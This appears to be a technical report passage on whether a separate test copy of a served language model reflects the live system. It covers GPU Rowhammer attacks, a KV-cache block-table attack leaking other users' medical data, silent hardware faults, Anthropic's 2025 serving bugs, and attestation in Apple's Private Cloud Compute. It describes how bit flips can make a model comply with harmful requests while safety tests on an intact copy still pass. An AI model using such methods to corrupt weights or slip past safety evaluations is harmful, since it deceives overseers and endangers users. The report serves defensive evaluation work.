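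*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack by the Toronto group behind GPUHammer. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. In four banks on each card, the group found 387 places where two bits had flipped within 16 bytes and two places where three had. All four cards had double flips, but only the A5000 had triple ones.

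Lin and colleagues could turn on ECC and repeat the test only on the A6000, because the cloud service hosting the other three cards didn't let them enable it. The A6000 recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. At that rate, they estimate that a cloud machine would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

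There was also one silent error, in which ECC miscorrected three flips and the program kept running. Lin and colleagues used it to gain full control of the host computer. They could do the same with some of the detected errors, because the GPU keeps using corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before it stops. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports these takeovers on all four cards, but the experiments with ECC enabled support that claim only for the A6000.

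### Which GPUs have flipped

The cards that had bit flips all use GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation and gaming GPUs. Most of the GPUs used to train and serve the largest models have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the memory chips on top of one another. The table combines the GPUHammer and GPUThor tests.

| Memory | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips on all four |
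| GDDR6 | A10, L4 and L40 data-centre GPUs, a laptop RTX 3080, newer Ada workstation cards | No flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2 | A30 data-centre GPU | No flips |
| HBM2e | A100 data-centre GPU | No flips with GPUHammer, no GPUThor test reported |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, B100 data-centre GPUs | No test reported |
| GDDR7 | RTX 5090 | No test reported |

GPUThor's failure to flip bits on some cards is weaker evidence than its success on others, because the tests on the unaffected cards covered only one gigabyte of memory each and a different method might succeed. The number of known flips on the A6000 rose from eight to tens of thousands in about a year. Laboratory tests on separate HBM2 chips have also produced flips after a row was opened about 20,000 times, so stacked memory isn't immune in principle.

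Lin and colleagues warn that triple flips could also defeat the ECC on an A100, which uses the same general kind of correction. But these experiments produced no flips on an A100, so the warning applies only if a future attack can cause them. The newest memory types also correct errors inside the chip, which hides single flips and makes an attack harder.

### BlockJack and another patient's symptoms

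A bit flip outside the model's weights can also change its answer. A serving program keeps a block table that lists each request's KV-cache blocks, and flipping one bit in that table could change block 12 to block 44. If block 44 exists, the server reads it without an error, even if it holds another person's data.

Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, studied this with a medical chatbot. One user asked about lung cancer and another about flu. After a single change to the second user's table, the chatbot answered as though that user had lung cancer, which revealed the first user's diagnosis. Similar changes exposed another user's information on all seven models tested.

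Making an answer less urgent can put someone's health at risk. In one example, a user described crushing chest pain, a numb arm and cold sweats, and the chatbot correctly advised urgent care. When its table pointed to someone else's description of mild pain after food and stress, the chatbot suggested less serious causes and no longer told the user to seek help immediately. Across 248 cases, between 5.2% and 41.1% of answers became less urgent while still seeming to fit the user's question. The figure varied with the chatbot and with which of five language models judged the answers, and no doctors rated them.

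On GPUs, Wang and colleagues changed the table in software, not with real bit flips. They used real Rowhammer only on a desktop computer, where vLLM ran on the CPU and kept its table in ordinary DDR4 memory. Of 142 attempts, 70 changed the table as planned, and 60 of those also changed the answer as expected.

Even these attempts relied on a special program with administrator rights to place the table in a vulnerable part of memory. A method that didn't need those rights succeeded in only 36 of 302 tries. BlockJack also paused the model server during each attempt, because the server's memory traffic slowed the hammering. The paper shows what a flip in the table can do, but it is weak evidence that someone could cause one on a busy GPU server.

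If test and live requests use the same server, a bit flip in its table could give a user an answer based on a tester's prompt. Running the copy on a separate server prevents this, but if both servers use the same memory chips, code in the copy might still flip a bit in the live server's table. One live user could then get an answer based on another live user's prompt.

### Ordinary programs and untrusted code

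The researchers caused all these flips deliberately. None of the teams tested whether ordinary model serving can cause them too, but it seems very unlikely, because even the easiest of GPUHammer's eight flips required opening one row about 12,300 times within a single refresh period.

If a language model server reads all its weights once every 22 milliseconds, it might in the worst case open each two-kilobyte memory row 64 times per pass, once for each 32-byte piece. That is less than 1% of the number of openings needed to flip a bit. Data that a program uses more often usually stays in the GPU's caches, so repeated reads don't reach the memory chips. The chips' built-in defence also protects against simple patterns of heavy use. Faulty chips can flip bits by accident, whether or not a test copy shares the hardware.

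The risk comes mainly from code written to cause bit flips. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, an attacker has to be able to run specially written code on a vulnerable GPU. A tester who only sends prompts to the copy normally can't do that, but a new software package or an AI agent with permission to run its own GPU programs can. The Next Web points out that such code is a danger even on a GPU that nobody else uses. Test copies are a likely place for it because people often use them to try out unfamiliar software.

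If code in the test copy flips a bit in the live model's weights, the two models no longer have identical weights. The copy's own weights are intact, so it still passes every test, but the result no longer applies to the live system. The damage lasts until the live server reloads its weights, which may be weeks later.

Users will quickly notice if accuracy drops to 0.1%, but a carefully chosen set of flips could be much harder to spot. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that used no more than 25 flips to make language models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. A safety test on the undamaged copy would still record refusals.

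### Error correction, checksums and separate GPUs

Turning on ECC is the easiest precaution, and it is still worthwhile after GPUThor. The A6000 had about 14,000 flips in each bank with ECC off, but only 94 detected errors and one silent error across four banks with ECC on. ECC replaces most hidden damage with crashes, which are bad for users but at least make the problem visible to engineers. It also makes a takeover much slower. On the A6000, the whole process took 1.1 minutes without ECC, while finding suitable flips alone took about four days with it.

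GDDR6 cards have ECC off by default because ECC uses memory and time. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC took up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and made machine-learning programs 3% to 10% slower. A team that measures speed should use the same ECC setting on the test copy as on the live system, or a difference in speed caused by ECC could look like an effect of the new code.

ECC also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in the count can be a sign of an attack. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it can record a silent error as a successful correction.

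A periodic checksum is a useful extra safeguard for weights. A checksum is a short number calculated from a large amount of data, and a well-chosen one changes if any single bit does. The server calculates it when it loads the model, then recalculates it from the GPU's memory at intervals. Lin and colleagues mention checksums as a defence in the GPUHammer paper but don't measure their overhead. A rough estimate suggests it is small. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which a GPU that reads 700 gigabytes a second can scan in 20 milliseconds. Doing this once a minute would use about 0.03% of the GPU's time.

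Checksums detect damage after it has happened. If the server answers ten requests a second and checks its weights once a minute, up to 600 answers could come from a damaged model before a check detects the problem. Checksums are particularly useful in a test, because the team can compare the live system's checksum with the copy's at the start and again at the end. A flipped weight normally stays wrong until the server reloads it, so a match at the end is good evidence that the live weights were intact throughout.

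A weight checksum can't protect the KV cache or the block table, because their contents change constantly. The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related serving program, have written patches for the block table that keep a separate record of each request's blocks. The server checks the table against this record before using the table, and in Wang and colleagues' tests both patches rejected the altered entries. The check adds some delay, but Wang and colleagues don't say how much. A program that has taken over the host could change both the record and the checksum.

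Giving the copy its own GPU prevents it from directly flipping bits in the live GPU's memory. MIG should have a similar effect on cards that support it, because it gives each partition separate memory channels. Lin and colleagues inferred this from MIG's design and didn't test it.

Two GPUs in one computer share its main memory and operating system, so if code on the test copy's GPU takes over the computer, it can also reach the live system's GPU. Nvidia recommends turning on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can access. According to OSG's summary of Nvidia's advice, this can block or substantially limit takeovers. In the GPUThor experiments, however, the attack that used the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on.

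ECC and regular checksums seem sufficient on a shared GPU if the test copy runs only reviewed code. Unreviewed code should run on a separate machine, at least if the GPUs are among the four models known to be vulnerable. That machine shouldn't hold passwords or access keys for the live system, because a program that takes over the machine could use them to reach it over the network.

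## Hardware faults that a test copy repeats or misses

A chip can compute wrongly even if nobody is deliberately flipping its bits. Google once found a processor core that made a consistent mistake when it encrypted data with AES, a standard encryption method. The same core could decrypt the result correctly because the errors cancelled, but decrypting the result elsewhere produced gibberish. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post about two early papers on such faults, quotes this case from Google's paper.

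If a test copy runs on the same faulty chip as the live system, both may make the same error, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it. A copy on a healthy chip can pass every test while the live system keeps giving users wrong answers. Comparing the two systems on identical requests could reveal this second problem, but many tests check only the copy's answers.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error. Programmers usually assume that broken hardware will stop working, so most software uses the wrong result like any other. The usual cause is a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed, and some defects have no effect until the chip has been in use for months.

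*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files disappeared from a database after decompression. Engineers traced the losses to one core of one processor, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. Because of the 0, the software treated a file as empty and didn't write it. Tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors.

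Google reported a similar rate that year, a few bad cores per several thousand machines. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) warned that small code changes could make a machine much less reliable. In one case, a correct change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines began to give wrong answers. A shadow test on such a machine could mislead a team. If only the candidate uses the faulty instructions, the team will blame the new code, but the candidate will look like an improvement if only the live version uses them.

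### Error rates in AI chips

More recent figures suggest that about one chip in 1,000 is faulty in this way. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 1,000 faulty chips per million at Google, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices. These are probably underestimates, since nobody can count errors that go unnoticed. An article published by SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, calls measuring a silent error rate "a contradiction in terms".

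A faulty chip usually produces correct outputs. Google checked samples of the work that known defective AI accelerators did during training. The median error rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked running time, or about one every 45 days.

The most detailed evidence on GPUs comes from ByteDance's *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language-model training. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google's estimate for training its Gemini models is similar, at one every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). At ByteDance's rate, a service with 100 GPUs would average one incident in about two years, if serving a model strains the chips as much as training does.

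Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Only a quarter had shown errors before going into service, and 40% first showed them after about a year. Clock speeds, temperatures and error-correction counts looked normal. Some GPUs made errors only for inputs within a certain range. Zheng and colleagues tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication in several number formats. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, but each gave wrong results in 32-bit arithmetic, 64-bit arithmetic or both. A copy that uses a different number format from the live system could therefore avoid the fault even on the same chip.

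Some errors were smaller than 0.001, and others were enormous. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a detailed simulation of a GPU's circuits, a minority of the errors were the single-bit flips that researchers often use to imitate faults, and wrong values appeared in regular patterns across the output.

These experiments mostly concern training, where one wrong number can spread to thousands of GPUs. A faulty chip serving a model usually corrupts only the answers it helps compute. Meta points out that this can still affect thousands of users, and that a corrupted answer can get past rules meant to protect privacy.

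### One faulty machine in 1,000

Suppose one machine in 1,000 is faulty, and a team tests n machines chosen at random from a large fleet. The chance that all of them are healthy is 0.999^n, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693

So the team has to test about 693 machines for an even chance of including a faulty one, and 2,995 for a 95% chance. If the rate applies to each GPU rather than each machine, and every server has eight GPUs, 87 servers are enough for an even chance.

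Most test copies run on one machine or a few. If a copy handles 3,000 requests on one machine without an error, the team has tested the software 3,000 times but has tested only one machine. A faulty machine elsewhere in a fleet of 1,000 would still handle about one live request in every 1,000.

Even a test that includes the faulty machine may miss the fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If each test had the same 2% chance of triggering the fault, one test on each of 693 machines would find a fault only about 1.4% of the time.

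### Two runs on the same faulty chip

How often a fault repeats determines whether comparing the live system with a copy on the same chip can reveal it. Suppose a faulty chip gets a particular calculation wrong with probability q, independently on each run, and the wrong result is always the same. The live system and the copy then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 100%, they always agree on the wrong answer. If q is 1%, they disagree about 2% of the time. If the copy ran on a healthy chip instead, they would disagree with probability q, so a separate chip is better at revealing the fault when q is above 50%.

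Real hardware faults vary widely in how often they recur when the same work is repeated. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs went wrong every time and others in as few as 0.000001% of replays. A faulty core at Facebook computed 1.1^53 as 0 on every attempt. Mitra and colleagues think repeating work on the same chip is still useful, because the chip's internal state differs from one run to the next.

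Lei and colleagues' results support this. Training software often computes the same intermediate result twice to save memory, and comparing the two results revealed 12 of the 18 incidents. They report that none of the faults they found occurred on every run. This is only weak evidence that faults that always give the same wrong result are rare, because their system confirms a fault by finding a mismatch between two runs and so would tend to miss them.

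A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes two supposedly independent systems fail together. Running the copy on a different chip prevents a single defective chip from causing both to fail. If each machine has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty, both will be faulty in about one pair in a million. But a flaw in the chip's design or a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) can affect every machine of the same type.

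Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing copies can't show which is right if every copy has the same error. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. This reasoning is reasonable for worn or badly made chips, but it doesn't apply to a compiler bug.

### Three faults in Anthropic's service

Three faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 show how much a model's answers can depend on where a request runs. None involved a defective chip. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the company serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

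| Fault | Where it occurred | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Vertex AI (chip types not given) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Wrong characters in answers | TPU servers for Anthropic's own service | Not given |
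| Compiler bug | TPU servers for Anthropic's own service | Not given |

The routing fault began on 5 August, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. The answers to these requests were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

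On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The history of the compiler bug begins in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable next token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers while the compiler had switched others to 32 bits, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

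Anthropic confirmed that this bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result could also depend on whether debugging tools were on and which operations ran before or after. A short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

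Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed tests, then tried the change on a small group. It says the evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints with the load-balancing change.

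An average score can easily hide a fault like the first one. As a rough calculation, suppose misrouting reduces the share of correct answers from 90% to 70% on the affected requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about one point. Even in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, the average would fall by only 3.2 points. A test copy that receives its prompts directly, bypassing the router, would show no drop.

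Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It replaced the approximate method with a slightly less efficient exact one, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

A copy on an Nvidia GPU could have passed every test that August while TPU servers were putting Thai words into English answers. Even a TPU copy could have missed the compiler bug if it used different batch sizes or had debugging tools turned on. If a company sends 60% of its requests to GPUs and 40% to TPUs, a clean test on a GPU puts no upper limit on the failure rate for the TPU requests. Each platform needs its own tests, at the batch sizes it uses in live service.

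### Repeating work on other chips

A team can record some live requests, repeat them on another machine away from users, and compare the answers. Suppose a service with 1,000 machines handles ten million requests a day, and a fault on one machine changes one answer in 1,000. That machine handles about 10,000 requests a day and gets about ten wrong. If the team repeats 1% of all requests, it will find a wrong answer from this machine about once every ten days. Repeating more requests finds the fault sooner but takes more computing.

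Comparing machines to find faults works best when healthy ones give identical results, which requires chips of the same type and software that controls rounding. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, changing the number of GPUs shifted training results by more than a faulty GPU did. Their system, SDCHunter, therefore fixes the order of every calculation before it compares groups of GPUs. It has found 40 faulty GPUs in production and adds less than 4% to training time.

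Running the test copy on a different type of chip protects against more of the faults that both copies could share, including compiler bugs like Anthropic's. But rounding then differs even between healthy machines, so engineers can look only for large gaps in probability, as in GRIEF's test. A team with both types of chip could run a test copy on the same type as the live system to look for defective chips, and another on the other type to look for platform bugs.

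Detailed logging can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues logged intermediate results in detail on two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the logging changed the timing. A test copy with detailed logging might therefore give correct answers on the same chip where the live system fails.

Another method, which takes less computation, checks the arithmetic. To multiply a row (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), a GPU computes (17, 14), which adds up to 31. It can also add up each row of the matrix first, giving 5 and 7, and compute 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If a fault turns the 17 into 19, the totals no longer match. Because the two totals are calculated differently, this check can detect an error that repeating the multiplication on the same chip would reproduce. Lei and colleagues combined such checks with comparisons of repeated work, and the combined system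 slowed training by 0.86% when it checked only a sample of the multiplications. The multiplication checks should also work for serving, but a server rarely computes the same intermediate results twice, so comparing repeats would require more extra computation there.

### Screening machines

Screening means running calculations with known answers on each machine and removing the machines that get them wrong. Mitra and colleagues report that on one Google server platform, a few days of tests before the servers went into use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, signs such as unusual crashes revealed 49%, and checks within the services found 10%.

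Standard GPU tests also miss many faults. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines that had known faults but had passed earlier screening, and the diagnostics identified two of the machines as faulty. One faulty GPU passed every test after a restart, but the error returned a month later.

Meta screens for hardware faults with two tools. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of service for maintenance, and Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside live work. Meta (2022) reported that both tools could find about 70% of the known faults, but Ripple took 15 days to find them and Fleetscanner took about six months. Only Fleetscanner found another 23%, and only Ripple found the remaining 7%. By 2025, Fleetscanner covered every machine within 45 to 60 days.

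Ripple reintroduces some of the risks of testing on live hardware. Meta warns that such tests can leave behind settings that slow the live work, and engineers have to schedule the tests carefully. Fleetscanner avoids these risks but keeps machines out of service for longer. Looking for suspicious crashes in existing logs adds no test load. Google flags a core if, for example, it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with five or more crashes of at least three kinds in 30 days. More than 70% of the cores flagged this way turned out to cause silent errors.

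### Quality tests on the live fleet

Sending test prompts through the live service tests parts that a separate copy can't, including the router and every type of chip in use. It also brings back most of the dangers of sharing, so the team should send only ordinary prompts, at a low rate. Each prompt needs its own cache salt, or the server may skip part of the computation that the team wants to test.

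If the router keeps each conversation on one server, as Anthropic's did, a thousand prompts in one conversation may test only that server. The team should start a new conversation for each prompt and record which server handled it.

Suppose a team sends one prompt a second, spread evenly over 1,000 machines, so that each machine receives about 86 a day. If one machine gets 10% of its answers wrong, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but that machine produces eight or nine failures a day. Sorting the results by machine would reveal the fault within a day or two, and sorting them by chip type could reveal a platform bug. A team with only a few live machines can send the same prompts directly to each one, as long as it also sends some through the router.

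## A separate test copy tied to the live system by attestation

A team can avoid most of the dangers of sharing hardware by giving the test copy its own machine. The team then has to show that the live system runs the same software, because otherwise the copy may pass its tests while users get a different version. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running, can provide much of the evidence.

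Apple uses attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple built it to protect privacy, but the design also lets outsiders run the server software on their own Macs and check that the live servers run nearly the same software.

### From a hash to a signed statement

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. If the live system's weights file and the copy's have the same digest, the files are almost certainly identical.

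The software around the file can still differ. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that saves a record beside each model, with the file's digest, the Python version and the versions of packages the model probably depends on. The library compares this record with the current machine before it loads the model. In 14 tests, it reported changes to relevant packages and ignored changes to unrelated ones. It tracks only some packages, so the model may behave differently even if the library reports no changes. The version changes it does report don't always affect the model's behaviour.

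Checking a 1-gibibyte file took 3.3 seconds. At that speed, checking the 14-gigabyte weights file of a seven-billion-parameter model would take about 43 seconds, a small delay for a server that restarts once a day.

Someone who can replace both the file and its record can make them match. Modelstamp can therefore add an authentication code, which it calculates from the record and a secret key. Dhekne confirmed in tests that anyone who holds the key can still produce a valid code, and that an old file with its old record still passes. A digital signature fixes the first problem, because the signer uses a private key and everyone else checks the signature with a public key that can't create one.

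A signed record doesn't prove that a distant server is using the software it describes. With attestation, the server's own hardware produces the record. For a live system and a copy on separate machines, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The team hashes the copy's code, settings and weights, and keeps the digests for reference.
2. When the live machine starts, its security hardware records the digest of each component before the component runs.
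3. A tester sends the live machine a new random number.
4. The security hardware signs the digests and the random number together, using a private key that is supposed never to leave it. Nobody can reuse an old statement, because it would contain the wrong number.
5. The tester uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to genuine hardware, then compares the digests with the copy's.

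The match covers only what the hardware measured. If the server fetches its weights after that measurement and nothing hashes them, it could be running any model. The digests also describe the files only at load time, so a team still needs regular weight checksums to detect later damage in memory.

Attestation can identify the machine as well as the software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes cloud customers checking a serial number to confirm that their work is running on the physical machine they were promised. A tester could use the same check to find out which machine in a fleet gave a wrong answer.

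### Apple's public log and research copy

In *Private Cloud Compute* (June 2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every version that goes into service and to list the digests of all its code in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log, but outsiders can detect it if Apple removes one. Before a user's device sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If Apple put unlogged software on a server, users' devices would refuse to send it any data.

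Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish its image. A version could therefore be serving users for weeks before outsiders can test it. A company testing its own software wouldn't have this delay.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced the test copy that October. The copy runs the server software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple adapted the boot process and the kernel (the core of the operating system) for the virtual machine, but the rest of the software runs exactly as it does on the servers. Researchers can change the software, debug it and send it requests.

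The models that answer those requests are "demonstration models", not the one that serves Apple's users. Researchers can therefore use the copy to check whether the software keeps or leaks data, which depends mainly on the code, but not to measure how often the live model gives a bad answer.

The Mac became a less faithful substitute in June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run on Google Cloud, on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs (Blackwell models, according to Nvidia). A Mac has neither type of chip, so it can't reproduce their rounding or a bug in their compilers.

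Apple also promised researchers access to live servers in a "research mode", with details to follow later in 2026. This could remove the two biggest differences between the research copy and the live system, depending on which model those servers run.

### Outside inspections

The research copy has helped find a serious flaw in the server software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker could write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting up, and could redirect its operating data to an outside machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

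Attestation would not have revealed this flaw, because the vulnerable program was part of the software that Apple had approved. But attestation does make the finding relevant to the live servers, since they ran the same program. The attack also required control of the configuration that a server loads at start-up. A researcher has that control on a Mac, but an attacker might not be able to get it on a live server.

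For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) sent modified requests to the live service. Each request carries tokens that show the device is allowed to use the service. Apple's published source code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but the live service accepted requests in which the researchers had replaced that signature with zeros. Tokens meant for a single use worked between two and five times. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but left the checks as they were.

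This mismatch is possible because attestation identifies the compiled program, not the source code people read. Apple publishes only part of the source, and outsiders can't rebuild an identical program from it. A setting might also have turned off the signature check. A team with its own test copy can avoid the first problem by building the software once and installing the same compiled files on both machines.

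Somebody also has to review the software that a digest identifies. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes systems reviewed by their own makers, by outside firms and by the wider community. Apple uses more than one kind of review. It invites researchers to inspect the software, and Apple (2026) has published a report, involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young, on its controls over preparing servers for use.

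### The same software under different conditions

According to Singh and colleagues, results from a testbed can't be generalised beyond the hardware, software, workload, timing and environment of the test. Attestation can confirm the software and identify the hardware, but it provides no evidence about workload or timing.

Attestation therefore supports the first of the five premises for applying a copy's results to the live system, which is that the two have the same weights, code and settings. Using a separate machine supports the fourth, that the test leaves the live system unchanged. It also helps with the fifth, about shared faults, but attestation won't detect a software bug or chip-design flaw that both systems have, because their digests will still match.

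The second and third premises, about load and stored state, need other evidence. Hashing the live cache wouldn't help much, because there is no correct digest to compare the result with.

Anthropic's faults in 2025 suggest where attestation would help. Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts. If the digests had covered that setting, a program that checked the server behind each answer could have detected the mistake. The same check would not have detected the compiler bug, because the servers were running exactly the software that Anthropic had installed.

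Apple's privacy rules make one of the missing premises easier to support and the other harder. Its servers delete a user's data after answering, so a test copy should have less stored state to match. This may be changing as the service takes on longer tasks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's security guide that mentions conversations with "bounded cross-request state". The list also mentions settings that Apple can change while a server is running, so a tester would need to know whether the attestation covers them.

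The rules also prevent Apple from recording users' requests and replaying them on a copy. It could use invented requests instead, but it would have to estimate the mix of lengths and subjects from the few measurements allowed to leave the servers. A company without such strict rules can keep a better record of its traffic, though this somewhat reduces its users' privacy.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

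Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs the statement. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack named TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server processor and its memory, and recovered the keys that Intel machines use for attestation. They could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which depends partly on the processor's attestation.

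Two other attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, defeated similar protections on machines with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access to the memory.

That reply won't satisfy a customer who worries mainly about the company that owns the building. The attacks matter much less for a team that keeps both machines in its own locked room, because anyone who could attach the equipment could probably also change the test results. A team that rents its live machines has to decide how far it trusts the provider's staff.

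To account for physical attacks on Google Cloud, Apple keeps a permanent list of every machine in the service. For any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple requires attestation based on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one manufacturer's key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also designed the original system so that nobody can steer a chosen person's requests to a particular server, which limits what an attacker gains by taking over one machine.

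### Evaluations inside attested hardware

A company can also run the evaluation inside attested hardware. The hardware hashes the model, the test questions and the scoring program, runs the test, and signs the score along with the three hashes. Anyone can then check that the score came from that model and those questions. The company can keep its weights secret, and the testers their questions, as long as both sides trust the program that handles them.

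The live servers must attest to the same weights digest to connect the score to the live system. They should also attest to the same serving software and settings, since a change in either can alter the answers. Even then, the signed score describes the model only under the load and cache contents of the evaluation. Signing the score also doesn't correct for a poor set of questions.

The TrojAI programme is an example of separate testing without attestation. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the programme to find trojans, hidden changes that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted trojan detectors and evaluators tested them on data withheld from the teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard.

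Keeping the data separate prevented teams from tuning their programs to the test. The teams had to trust the evaluators about what had run, which seems reasonable in a contest run by a government agency. This would work less well for a company that wants to prove something about a deployed model, because a leaderboard score doesn't show that the tested file is the one serving users.

### Comparing the answers instead

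If the live system can't provide an attestation, a team can send the same prompts to both systems and test whether the answers come from the same model. Dittmar and colleagues used a simple version of this while running benchmarks on Apple's live model from December 2025 to early March 2026, repeating selected requests to see whether the model had changed. The answers stayed the same, even though Apple and Google had announced a new model in January.

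If the system's answers are repeatable, the team can count any changed answer as a test failure. When 300 randomly chosen prompts all give the same answers as before, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such prompts now get a different answer. On a busy server with ordinary kernels, rounding alone can change the wording, so the team has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs.

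Suppose the copy gives a certain kind of answer with probability p and the live system gives it with probability q. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent answers from each system. The number 7.85 comes from the two error rates. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows for rare failures.

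| Copy | Live system | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 385 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The 23,500 requests in the last row would be difficult to send to Apple's service. Dittmar and colleagues found that one access token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, so sending them all would take more than three weeks. Some tokens stopped working for a month or two after only 400 requests in a day. The team would also have to allow for repeated testing, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year.

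More sensitive methods compare whole answers instead of counting one kind of answer. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published a test that measures whether texts from two services differ more from each other than texts from the same service do. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights. They applied it in summer 2024 to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original weights.

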